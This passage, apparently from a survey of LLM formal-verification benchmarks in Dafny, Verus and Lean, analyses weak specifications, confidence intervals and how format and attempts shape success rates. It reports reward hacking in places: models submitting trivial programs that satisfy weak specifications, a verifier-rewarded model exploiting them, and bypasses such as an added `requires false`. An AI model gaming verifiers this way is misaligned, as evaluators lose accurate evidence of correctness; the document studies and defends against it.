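Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source, looking for poor specifications as well as cheating. Across the three languages, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The only problem they found with the Dafny solutions was unnecessary lemmas, but they note that models gave trivial solutions where a specification was weak. Translation produced many weak specifications in Verus, including versions of BigNum that differed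 from the Dafny originals. Some weak specifications in Lean came from the original sources.

In a sample of 125 files, the most the inspection can have covered, the percentages correspond to about 11 weak specifications and 19 poor translations. If the files were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be:

| Defect | Files (of 125) | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 11 | 9% | 5% to 15% |
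| Poor translation | 19 | 15% | 10% to 23% |
| Either | 30 | 24% | 17% to 32% |

The real uncertainty is larger because the sample gives every source the same weight. FVAPPS, whose specifications Bursuc and colleagues call weaker, supplies at most five of the 125 files but almost a third of the tasks that at least one model solved (about 1,675 of roughly 5,200). The models solved only three BigNum tasks in Verus, so five successful files from that source must repeat some tasks.

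Five inspected files per source are too few to estimate any one source's defect rate precisely. Even if all five were sound, up to 45% of that source's successful solutions could rest on defective specifications, at 95% confidence. Readers also cannot subtract the pooled 9% from the Dafny success rate, because the paper does not break the 9% down by language. Those who need separate figures can start from the inspection reports in Bursuc and colleagues' repository.

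The inspection covered only solved tasks. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. The share among solved tasks is the relevant one for interpreting a success rate.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. Zhao and colleagues cite the company Harmonic, which reported specification errors in 10% of VERINA, even though VERINA's builders had validated it with tests. VERINA is also one of the sources of the vericoding benchmark.

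In a more systematic study, Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one for every valid input. They checked the labels that two existing datasets had given to 3,910 verified Dafny methods. In dafny-synthesis, where people had assigned the labels by hand, 20 of 218 were wrong. In 19 of those 20 cases, they had labeled a weak specification strong. Human reviewers therefore tend to miss permitted outputs that they did not have in mind.

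A specification is usually called weak if it admits programs its author would call wrong. Silva and colleagues use a stricter definition. If `BinarySearch` had the extra postcondition and searched for 5 in an array that contains it twice, either position would be a correct answer, but they would still call the specification weak. Of their 3,910 specifications, 3,323 (85%) are weak in this sense, but that figure doesn't estimate how many allow wrong programs.

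### Finding the gaps before a model does

A simple first check is to see whether a program that only returns a constant or an empty value verifies. Breen and colleagues generated such programs for their 250 competition problems in Dafny, and none verified in the 234 cases where the test applied. The same check would have caught LC0033. It would catch `BinarySearch` only if the constants included a value like -2, since a body that always returns 0 or -1 fails to verify.

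Silva and colleagues search more widely, using a tool that makes small changes to a correct program and keeps the versions that still verify against the same specification. The tool runs the original and each changed version on generated inputs. If their outputs differ on an input, the changed program and that input form a certificate of weakness, which anyone can recheck with Dafny.

One certificate concerns a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The only postcondition on the result is that it is not negative, so a program that always returns 0 passes. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The dataset had labelled this specification strong. The automatic search found certificates for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications, so failing to find one does not prove that a specification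 is strong.

To prove that a specification is strong, the tool writes a second method that calls the original twice with equal inputs, and Dafny tries to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny checks a call using only the called method's postconditions, not its body, so the proof can succeed only if the postconditions allow just one output for each input. Silva and colleagues also check for preconditions that no input can meet, because any program satisfies a specification with such a precondition.

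A vericoding benchmark often has no original program to change, but it may have several models' solutions to the same task. Running these on the same inputs would be a similar test. If two verified solutions return different results, the specification allows both, and a person can decide whether it should.

Tests can check the specification as well as the program. Loughridge and colleagues propose testing model-written specifications with positive cases that a specification should accept and negative cases that it should reject. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems in Verus, uses negative cases and manual review. It also requires a reference program that an online judge has accepted and a proof that this program meets the specification. The proof shows that the specification does not rule out the reference program.

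These checks find different faults. The table applies them to the three defective specifications from the vericoding and DafnyBench examples.

| Check | `BinarySearch` | LC0033 | DA0043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or empty output | finds the gap if it tries a value like -2 | finds the gap | misses the error |
| Second program with a different output | can find the gap | can find the gap | misses the error |
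| Negative test cases | find the gap if one has a result like -2 | find the gap if one omits a number | find the error if one has suitable negative limits |
| Proof for a correct reference program | misses the gap | misses the gap | finds the error |

DA0043 passes the first two checks because its specification allows exactly one output for every input. This makes it strong by the definition of Silva and colleagues, although that output is wrong for some inputs. None of these checks detects copying either. A specification can be strong and correct and still reveal the whole implementation, as in `Triple`. To find such cases, someone has to compare the definitions with the programs that models submit.

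### When the model also writes the specification

In a third format, the model starts from a description in ordinary language and writes the specification, the program and the proof. The model itself can then introduce a gap between what the verifier accepts and the intended task. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this gap can be.

A reproduction of an earlier system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, using Claude Opus 4.7, generated ten programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had a postcondition that did not refer to a predicate or function in a separate specification, and 1.9% had one that did.

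The example in the system's prompt probably explains much of this. It contains a method without postconditions and a main program with `expect` statements, which compare results with known answers when the program runs. During verification, Dafny assumes these statements instead of proving them. For most accepted programs, the proof therefore covered only properties such as termination and valid array indices. The evidence that these programs were correct came instead from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed.

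Vempaty and colleagues got the 1.9% figure by checking whether postconditions refer to a separately defined name, so it is also not a count of meaningful specifications. They point out that a useful postcondition may not need such a name. `Triple` would fail this check because its postcondition contains only a formula, and `BinarySearch` would fail because only its precondition uses `sorted`. DA0043 would pass despite its faulty definition.

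Their own system, VCG, requires such a reference for every verified part. They translated the verified programs into Rust and ran tests that the model had not seen.

| Rust benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Fully verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

These failures could come from an inadequate specification or from errors in the translation to Rust, the test program or the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues do not separate these causes, so the percentages do not measure how often specifications are weak.

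Passing the hidden tests does not show that a specification is adequate either. Vempaty and colleagues took the 1,316 fully verified programs that passed the hidden tests on the VeriContest problems and applied VeriContest's full evaluation, which also compares the preconditions with the intended ones and runs the postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 (40.7%) passed. A model can write a correct program with a specification that would also accept a wrong one, just as the original `BinarySearch` works despite its postconditions.

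The risk is greater when the model writes a specification for code that may contain errors. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that incorrect code can then pass verification because the specification is too weak or repeats the code's mistake. More advanced prompts did not fully prevent this.

These percentages do not apply to hint completion or vericoding, where the benchmark supplies the specification and the model cannot leave out a postcondition. The benchmark's builder can still leave one out, so it is worth checking every task for missing postconditions. The same tests can be used, and they take less work when the specification is fixed. A builder can run the postconditions on correct and incorrect outputs once, before any model attempts the task. Hidden tests of the program have to run again for every solution to a specification-to-code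 task. In hint completion, one run on the supplied program is enough, provided a diff shows that the program has not changed.

### Verified programs that are too slow

Breen and colleagues used tests in this way on a specification-to-code benchmark. Their system, AxDafny, which also solves 92.7% of DafnyBench, writes Dafny programs for competition problems from LiveCodeBench-Pro. They compiled the verified programs to Python and ran them on the original tests.

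| Difficulty | Tasks | Verified | Passed the tests | Exceeded the time limit | Exceeded the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Only 38 of the 127 verified programs passed, but none of the others failed because of a wrong answer. This is encouraging evidence about the specifications, which Breen and colleagues had reviewed and corrected. But it is incomplete, because a program that runs out of time on one test may never be run on a later test that it would have answered wrongly.

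Breen and colleagues give two reasons for the slow programs. First, the specifications define the result a program must return but generally do not limit its time or memory, so a model can choose a simple, slow algorithm because it is easier to verify, such as the search that inspects every element. Second, the Python code Dafny generates for sets and maps can be slower than ordinary Python, so the compiler rather than the algorithm may cause some failures. Breen and colleagues added a compatibility layer to reduce this slowdown but do not report how many failures the generated code still causes.

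Whether a slow program counts as wrong depends on what the benchmark is for. In a programming competition, a slow program counts as wrong, so a specification that ignores running time is too weak. If the benchmark only tests whether a model can write a correct program and its proof, a slow solution succeeds. Hint completion avoids the issue because the supplied program already determines the algorithm.

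## What the two success rates measure

In hint completion, the success rate is the share of supplied programs that a model can prove correct. In specification-to-code tasks, it is the share of specifications for which the model can write a program of its own and prove it correct. The difference between the two rates is evidence about the formats only if the tasks, models and test conditions are otherwise alike, which is difficult to arrange.

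### One source in both formats

Bursuc and colleagues offer the closest available comparison. In September 2025 they published results for seven models on the 782 original DafnyBench tasks. They also ran these models and two others on 443 Dafny specification-to-code tasks they had made from the same programs.

| Model | Hint completion | Specification-to-code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
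| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% | 67.0% | 22.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.2% | 61.2% | 24.0 |
| Grok Code | 82.1% | 52.8% | 29.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 81.6% (278 tasks) | 20.3% | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.3% (437 tasks) | 58.2% | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73.8% (621 tasks) | 30.2% | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% (768 tasks) | 63.9% | 8.1 |
| Model union | 96.8% | 71.9% | 24.9 |

A number in brackets is the sample size for a model that did not run on all 782 tasks. The model union is the share of tasks that at least one model solved.

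Every model scores higher on hint completion than on specification-to-code, but the ranking differs between the two formats. Claude Opus 4.1 leads in both, while GPT-5 comes last of the seven in hint completion and second in specification-to-code. Bursuc and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low hint score to a token limit. They allowed 8,196 tokens per answer, twice the limit of the 2024 tests, because recent models write out more reasoning before they answer. If an answer reached the limit, they retried up to three times and then counted the attempt as failed. GPT-5's 72.0% on hint completion therefore partly reflects whether its reasoning was short enough to fit within the limit.

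The evidence that the two formats favour different models is weaker than the table suggests. Without GPT-5, the top two models are the same in both formats. Among the rest, GLM-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro move the most, with GLM-4.5 falling two places and Gemini 2.5 Pro rising two. Something may also have gone wrong in the run where GLM-4.5 scored 20.3%, because it scored between 41% and 67% on every other Dafny source except BigNum.

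### What else differs

The two columns differ in several ways, not just in format. In the table below, "widens" means that a difference probably makes hint completion look easier relative to specification-to-code.

| Difference | Hint completion | Specification-to-code | Probable effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of task | whole file, about two methods on average | one method and what it depends on | narrows |
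| Selection | all 782 files, some of which do not compile | the 443 of 929 tasks that passed the checks | probably narrows |
| Lemmas | statements stay in the file | the model has to find them | widens |
| Attempts | ten | five | widens |
| Length of answer | whole program, within 8,196 tokens | only the text for the slots | narrows |
| Tasks that pass with nothing added | 26.9% | none, because screening rejects the placeholder | widens |
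| Protection of the task | rule on `requires` and `ensures`, two banned constructs | slots and a search for known bypasses | widens |
| Prompt | the original from 2024 | a new one with sample syntax | unknown |

The rough size of some of these effects is known. In tests by Loughridge and colleagues in 2024, the best models solved about 54% of the tasks on the first attempt and about 65% by the fifth. After ten attempts the top score was 67.8%, so the last five attempts added about three points. Edits to the supplied program added 2.4 points in the later test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a 22-point gap.

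Breen and colleagues found that their system, AxDafny, made most of its gains on DafnyBench within five rounds but kept improving for longer when it also had to write the code. A limit of five attempts may therefore have lowered the specification-to-code scores by more than three points.

The comparison shows that, under these conditions, 2025 models succeeded less often when they had to supply code, lemmas and proof together than when they had to supply only hints. It does not show how much of the gap comes from writing code. To find out, someone would have to restore the original implementations to the 443 files, delete their hints, and run both versions with the same number of attempts and the same checks.

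*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of software projects in Lean, is closer to that design because it tests the same coding agents in a code-and-proof mode and a proof-only mode. It counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it. Easy specifications could inflate a partial score, and in code-and-proof mode the agent's code may violate a specification that the agent didn't prove.

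### Subtracting the tasks that need no hints

DafnyBench's no-model baseline of 26.9% is part of every published score. If a model solves every task that passes unaided, its success rate on the remaining tasks is

adjusted rate = (s − b) / (1 − b)

where s is the published rate and b is the baseline. For Claude 3 Opus, the best model of 2024, this gives (67.8 − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9) = 40.9 / 73.1, or about 56%. In numbers of tasks, the model solved about 530 of 782, of which 210 needed no hints, so it solved 320 of the other 572.

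| Model | Published rate | Rate on tasks that need hints |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b (2024) | 28.0% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 44.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 59.3% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 59.8% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 67.8% | 56% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 72.0% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 85.2% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 89.2% | 85% |

The correction matters most for weak models. CodeLlama's published score is more than 40% of Claude 3 Opus's, although CodeLlama solved almost none of the tasks that required any work. The correction doesn't change the ratio between two models' failure rates, because both models fail only on tasks outside the baseline. The failure rate fell from 32.2% for Claude 3 Opus to 10.8% for Claude Opus 4.1, a reduction of two thirds with or without the correction.

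The formula is correct only if the model solves every task that needs no hints. A model can fail such a task, for example by adding a false invariant, miscopying a line or running out of tokens. Because the total number of solved tasks is fixed, each such failure means that the model solved one more task that needs hints than the formula gives. The adjusted rate is therefore a lower bound.

The baseline also comes from Dafny 4.3.0, while the 2025 results come from 4.11.0. This difference hardly matters for Claude Opus 4.1, whose adjusted rate would be 85.6% with a baseline of 25% and 84.6% with a baseline of 30%.

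These adjusted rates shouldn't be compared directly with the specification-to-code scores, because the 443 tasks behind those scores also include programs that need no hints, and these are probably among the easiest in that format too. A direct comparison would shrink Claude Opus 4.1's gap from 22 points to 18 and put GPT-5's hint completion slightly below its specification-to-code score. A fair correction would remove the same programs from both sets of tasks. Bursuc and colleagues have published the outcome of all 55,397 specification-to-code runs, so much of the data for this already exists.

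Bakšys and colleagues avoid the problem on MINIF2F-DAFNY, their set of mathematics problems, by reporting the baseline separately. They report that 153 of the 244 problems (62.7%) were solved, of which 95 needed no proof text and 58 were added by the language model. Those 58 are 39% of the 149 problems that needed a proof.

### One model or several

The abstract of the vericoding paper states that progress in language models has raised success on "pure Dafny verification from 68% to 96%" in a year. The 68% is the score of one model, Claude 3 Opus. The 96% is the union of seven models, meaning the share of tasks that at least one of them solved, and the results table gives it as 96.8%. The best single-model score rose from 67.8% to 89.2%, a gain of 21 points instead of 28. The body of the paper gives both the single-model figure and the union, but the conclusion again mentions only the union.

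The union has more chances to solve each task because seven models with ten attempts each can produce up to 70 answers, compared with ten from Claude 3 Opus alone. Loughridge and colleagues tested five models in 2024 but did not publish the success rate of their union, so there is no earlier union rate to compare with 96.8%.

Unions are still useful. Someone who can afford to run several models can reach that rate, because the verifier identifies the answer that worked. A union also puts an upper bound on the number of impossible tasks. Together, the models solved 757 of the 782 DafnyBench tasks, so at most 25 can be impossible, provided the checks caught every improper solution. A builder can look for impossible tasks directly by running the verifier on the reference programs again. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) does this for three other benchmarks and discards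 any task whose reference program fails with the verifier version in use. One of the 132 programs in HumanEval-Dafny failed.

The headline rates for the whole vericoding benchmark are unions too, in this case of nine models.

| Tasks | Best single model | Its rate | Model union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny (2,334) | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (2,166) | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean without FVAPPS (2,361) | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |
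| FVAPPS, in Lean (4,006) | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 41.8% |

The rates also depend heavily on the mix of sources. In Dafny, the nine models together solved 95.9% of the tasks from VerifiedCogen and 93.2% of those from HumanEval, but only 48.4% of those from BigNum, even with ten attempts. The next lowest combined rate was 71.9%, for the tasks cut from DafnyBench. Claude Opus 4.1 alone solved 67.0% of these, so the other eight models added only 4.9 points.

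Differences in success rates between languages are weak evidence about the languages themselves. Together, the models solved about 35% of the DafnyBench-derived tasks in Verus and 34% in Lean, roughly half the Dafny rate, but translation faults affect many of the Verus versions. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the Lean rate is low because models have trained mainly on mathematical proofs. They add that a person writing Lean sees the proof state constantly, whereas their models saw it only five times per task.

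### Whether writing the code makes the task harder

*P3* (2026) sorts benchmarks by what the model has to write and labels DafnyBench "proof only" and the vericoding benchmark "code + proof". Having to write code as well does not make specification-to-code strictly harder than hint completion, because the model doesn't have to prove the same program in both formats.

Hints that solve a hint-completion task, combined with the supplied program, also solve the specification-to-code version of that task. Specification-to-code also accepts other programs that meet the specification, so it has more acceptable answers, but the model has to find one without seeing the original program.

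A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Let c be the chance that a language model writes a correct program, q the chance that it can then prove that program, and p the chance that it can prove a program supplied by someone else. Its success rate is p in hint completion and c × q in specification-to-code. The second format is harder only if

c × q < p

If models write correct code almost every time, c is close to 1 and the comparison depends on whether they prove their own programs more easily than other people's. Bursuc and colleagues report that models "easily generate implementations" but struggle with the invariants, assertions and tactics.

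On VeriContest, the benchmark of competition problems in Verus, GPT-5.5 had the highest scores of the ten models that the benchmark's builders tested, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). It wrote correct code from 92.18% of the descriptions but completed the proof for only 13.95% of the supplied programs. With c = 0.9218 and p = 0.1395, specification-to-code would be the easier format if q, the rate at which GPT-5.5 proves its own programs, were above 15.1%, which is only slightly higher than its rate on the supplied ones. The estimate is rough because it treats the chances as equal for all tasks and because the code score is for programs written from ordinary-language descriptions.

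The CLEVER task about sums of the previous four numbers, LC0045, shows how much the choice of program can matter. The listing below shows two correct programs for the task, both written as Dafny loops for this comparison. One is a translation of GPT-5's solution, which carries four consecutive numbers forward. F(i) is the number at position i of the sequence.

```
// Program 1: shift the four numbers along
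var a, b, c, d := 0, 0, 2, 0;
var i := 0;
while i < n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n
  invariant a == F(i) && b == F(i+1) && c == F(i+2) && d == F(i+3)
{
  a, b, c, d := b, c, d, a + b + c + d;
  i := i + 1;
}
return a;

// Program 2: overwrite the oldest of four stored numbers
var s := [0, 0, 2, 0];
var i := 0;
while i < n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n && |s| == 4
  invariant forall j :: i <= j < i + 4 ==> s[j % 4] == F(j)
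{
  s := s[i % 4 := s[0] + s[1] + s[2] + s[3]];
  i := i + 1;
}
return s[n % 4];
```

Program 1 is easy to prove for the same reason as GPT-5's solution. Program 2 takes the same number of steps, but its stored numbers are rarely in order, so the invariant has to use the remainder of each position after division by 4 to locate each number. To show that a pass preserves the invariant, the verifier must establish that the four stored numbers are F(i) to F(i+3) in some order, which may take a separate assertion for each possible remainder of i.

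A model that receives only the specification can avoid reasoning about remainders by writing program 1, but if a hint-completion task supplies program 2, the model has to prove that program correct.

This freedom probably helps less on DafnyBench than on ordinary code. Every program in DafnyBench passed the verifier, so its programmer had already found a version that could be proved, and many programmers will have rewritten their code to get there. VeriContest's supplied programs also had to pass an online judge. Code from outside the verification community has not been adjusted this way, so a DafnyBench score may overstate how well a model could prove it correct.

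Writing the code can also be the hard part. For a difficult competition problem, c may be far below 1, and a supplied program then provides the algorithm. The lemmas that the benchmark removed also add to the work. On the DafnyBench material, this extra work seems to outweigh the benefit of choosing the program, at least for 2025 models. That conclusion is tentative because the test conditions also differed in other ways.

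Loughridge and colleagues found that hint completion succeeds less often on longer programs and on programs with more hint text. Bursuc and colleagues found a similar pattern in specification-to-code, where longer solutions fail more often, though the length of the specification predicts little. The link with solution length is harder to interpret because the model determines that length. It may write more when a task is difficult, so length could be a result of difficulty as well as a cause.

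### Hint-completion scores since 2025

Banerjee et al. and Breen et al. have since published higher scores for complete systems built around a model. They used different test conditions from each other and from the earlier tests.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Task files | What the check protects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 10 | original | `requires` and `ensures` | 67.8% |
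| Same procedure, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 | original | `requires` and `ensures` | 89.2% |
| DafnyPro, January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 70 repaired | everything except hints | 86.2% |
| DafnyPro, January 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 70 repaired | everything except hints | 85.7% |
| AxDafny, June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | not stated | `requires` and `ensures`, then a model's review | 92.7% |
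| AxDafny, June 2026 | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 20 | not stated | `requires` and `ensures`, then a model's review | 88.9% |

DafnyPro adds two aids to the usual loop of attempts and error messages. One removes invariants that Dafny cannot prove and tries the remaining ones alone, which raises the success rate by about three points. The other supplies eight general proof strategies written by an expert, such as the assertion about whole arrays, and raises it by about ten. Together with the repaired files, these aids account for the whole rise from about 70% to 86% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.1 scored above 86% with error messages alone, so the choice of model mattered more than the aids.

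Small models have improved too. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, that solved 68% and 70% of their 197 test programs within five attempts. These scores are about the same as Claude 3 Opus's in 2024.

Breen and colleagues claim a 6.5-point lead for AxDafny over DafnyPro's 86.2%, which they treat as the strongest earlier result. They do not list the 89.2% that Bursuc and colleagues had published nine months earlier. AxDafny's lead over that result is 3.5 points, or about 27 tasks.

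Even this smaller lead comes from tests run under different conditions. AxDafny had twice as many attempts. Its automatic check requires the submission to contain the original `requires` and `ensures` clauses, but it would accept an added `requires false` or a changed line of code. Only the reviewing language model could reject those edits. DafnyPro's check is stricter, and its score also depends on repaired files, which added almost four points.

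The rules about lemmas matter as much. When Breen and colleagues let GPT-5.5 add helper lemmas, its score rose from 88.9% to 92.0%. Each of these choices can change a result by about as much as the lead.

The number of attempts has an even larger effect. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5 solved 54.6% of DafnyBench at medium reasoning, almost the same as the best models of 2024 on their first try. With more attempts, those older models levelled off near 65%, while GPT-5.5 reached 88.9% inside AxDafny. For this model, most of the progress since 2024 seems to come from using the verifier's feedback better, which Loughridge and colleagues had identified as a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the first attempt, with 68.5%.

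### Newer specification-to-code scores

Breen and colleagues also ran AxDafny on LCB-Pro-Dafny, their own set of 250 competition problems with Dafny specifications.

| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5.5, one attempt | AxDafny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 13.0% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 100 | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Hard | 50 | 4.0% | 28.0% |
| All | 250 | 11.6% | 56.4% |

The 56.4% is far below AxDafny's 92.7% on DafnyBench, but the two figures probably come from different models. The 56.4% probably comes from GPT-5.5 at low reasoning, because that model solved 75 of 100 easy tasks in a separate comparison, the same number as in the table, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77. With GPT-5.5 at low reasoning, AxDafny reached 85.3% on DafnyBench, so the gap on the same model is probably about 29 points.

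The problems differ in difficulty as well as format, and the difference in difficulty can account for a gap of this size. At medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 86% of the easy competition problems. It solved 88.9% of DafnyBench, which is about 85% of the tasks that need hints. Writing both the code and the proof for easy competition problems was therefore no harder for the system than proving DafnyBench's programs, but it usually failed on the hard competition problems.

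Tan reports newer results for Lean. On a pilot set from the vericoding benchmark, a system that splits a proof into smaller goals raised a fixed model's success rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. On VERINA, a version of the system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

Tan also trained a model on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, rewarding it whenever its program verified. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications. A later training run on a filtered set of tasks raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. A specification-to-code score can therefore be much less reliable for a model rewarded for passing the verifier than for one that was never trained on such tasks.

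### Programs with several functions

Most tasks in either format concern a small program. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests larger combinations of functions with DafnyComp, a set of 300 Dafny programs. Each program chains two to five functions from LeetCode problems, passing the output of one to the next. The best of 13 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 7% of the programs to verify within eight attempts.

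DafnyComp gives the model the implementation, invariants and assertions, but removes the `requires`, `ensures`, `reads`, `modifies` and `decreases` clauses. The model therefore writes most of the specification for existing code, a task that fits neither format. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a function that adds up the digits of a number lacks the postcondition that its result is not negative. The function is correct, but the next function in the chain requires a non-negative input, and Dafny cannot prove that it gets one. Xu and colleagues attribute 39.2% of the 900 failures they analysed to this kind of specification failure.

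The DafnyComp paper contrasts its results with the 67.8% on DafnyBench and concludes that models fail when functions interact. The two tests differ in too many ways to support that conclusion. DafnyBench supplies the specifications that DafnyComp removes, and it returns error messages between attempts, whereas DafnyComp's main results come from repeated sampling. DafnyBench files also contain two methods on average, although the paper describes that benchmark as limited to single functions.

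The paper's headline mean verification rate of 3.69% is also doubtful, because the 13 results in its table for eight attempts average about 1.3%.

The digit-sum example still shows a skill that hint completion cannot measure. When the benchmark supplies every contract between functions, the model never has to specify what one function must guarantee to the next. In a specification-to-code task, it has to do this only for helper functions it writes itself, and it can often avoid doing so by writing everything in one method.

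## Choosing a format and reporting the result

A benchmark should supply what its intended users already have and leave the model to write what they need. Hint completion suits engineers who have finished code and a specification, because it tests whether a model can prove that the code meets the specification. Specification-to-code tasks suit teams that trust their specification and want new code. If users have only a description in ordinary language, the model also has to write the specification, and someone has to check it.

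| Already available | The model writes | Main risk to the score |
|---|---|---|
| specification and code | hints | the model edits the code |
| specification | code and hints | the specification accepts useless programs |
| code | specification and hints | the specification repeats the code's errors |
| description | specification, code and hints | the specification misses the intended task |

### The same problems with different parts supplied

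On the DafnyBench material, the best model scored 22 points lower in specification-to-code than in hint completion, but the two tests also differed in other ways. *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (Shefer, Engel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same problems in six modes, each supplying different parts of the program. The problems come from HumanEval and have verified solutions in Dafny, Verus and Nagini, a verifier for Python.

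The model had up to five rounds to repair its answer using the verifier's error messages. Shefer and colleagues ran the whole experiment five times and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded. In the table, "definitions" are functions used in the preconditions and postconditions, like `sorted` in `BinarySearch`.

| Mode | The model receives | The model writes | Dafny (132) | Nagini (106) | Verus (55) |
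|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | specification, code | hints | 113 (86%) | 70 (66%) | 25 (45%) |
| 2 | definitions, code | conditions, hints | 104 (79%) | 57 (54%) | 17 (31%) |
| 3 | specification | code, hints | 114 (86%) | 67 (63%) | 20 (36%) |
| 4 | specification, description | code, hints | 108 (82%) | 67 (63%) | 22 (40%) |
| 5 | definitions, description | conditions, code, hints | 80 (61%) | 44 (42%) | 13 (24%) |
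| 6 | description | definitions, conditions, code, hints | 38 (29%) | 16 (15%) | 8 (15%) |

The results for hint completion (mode 1) and specification-to-code (mode 3) differ by one problem in Dafny, three in Nagini and five in Verus. An exact McNemar test can show whether such a difference is likely to be chance, using only the problems that the model solved in one mode but not the other. The Verus difference would be most convincing if mode 1 had solved every problem that mode 3 solved, plus five more. Even then, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. So none of the three languages shows a clear difference between the formats, although the samples are too small to rule out a moderate one.

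Shefer and colleagues also close the main loopholes in the comparison. They check that the model left the supplied parts unchanged, forbid implementations from using the specification's definitions, and leave out some problems whose specification duplicates the implementation.

HumanEval problems are short and easy to program, which may be why writing the code added so little difficulty. On harder problems, the model might fail to find an algorithm. Counting a task as solved if any of five runs succeeds could also hide a difference that a single run would show. Some of the programs are single functions that verify without hints, so mode 1 probably includes tasks that need no work. Shefer and colleagues do not report a no-model baseline.

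Withholding the specification made a much larger difference. In Dafny, the success rate fell from 82% in mode 4 to 61% when the model had to write the conditions, and to 29% when it also had to write the definitions. Part of the last drop may come from how the evaluation checks the model's specification. For each method, the evaluation creates a wrapper that has the reference specification and calls the model's method. The verifier must then prove that the model's conditions imply the reference ones. Sometimes the verifier cannot prove that two identical helper functions are equal, so a correct specification can fail.

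Adding a description to the specification had no consistent effect, although Shefer and colleagues consider this combination the most realistic use. The low Verus scores reflect type errors as well as proof ability. In mode 1, Verus reported 192 type errors and 50 failed invariants, while failed invariants were the most common error in Dafny.

### Benchmarks that score the parts separately

When a model writes the code, specification and proof, a single pass rate does not show which of them failed. VERINA, by Ye and colleagues, therefore scores each one separately. Of its 189 Lean tasks, 108 come from two Dafny collections and 81 from students' coursework. Every task has a reference program, a reference specification, and tests with both correct and incorrect outputs. A researcher can give the model any of these parts and ask for the rest. The reference specifications avoid definitions that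 a model could turn directly into code.

With one attempt per task, o3 wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks, compared with success rates of 72.6% for code and 4.9% for proofs. Goedel Prover V2, a model specialised in theorem proving, proved 11.2%. Repeated attempts with Lean's error messages raised the proof rate to as much as 20.1% after 64 rounds.

CLEVER has 161 Lean tasks and also requires all three parts. The model's specification must be equivalent to a hidden reference, so a proof that the code meets a weaker specification does not count.

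Separate scoring still depends on the quality of the reference specifications. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER. Their method takes a known input and its correct output, checks that the specification accepts both, and then searches at random for another output that it also accepts. In one example, the postcondition requires only that the array have a certain property if the result is true. A program that always returns false satisfies this, so the search finds the gap immediately. A person still has to decide whether the other output should be allowed.

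*VeriContest* has 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Verus, each with a reference proof. A 2026 revision of the benchmark changed the scores. The table gives GPT-5.5's results with one attempt per problem.

| Task | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Code from a description | 92.18% | 97.51% |
| Specification from a description | 48.31% | 57.16% |
| Proof for supplied code and specification | 13.95% | 13.82% |
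| All three from a description | 5.29% | 6.76% |

In the revised version, multiplying GPT-5.5's three separate rates gives 7.7%, close to the 6.76% it achieved when it had to write everything. For Claude Opus 4.7, the product is 3.3%, and the model scored 3.58%. For these two models, the separate rates roughly explain the combined score, and the proof is the main obstacle.

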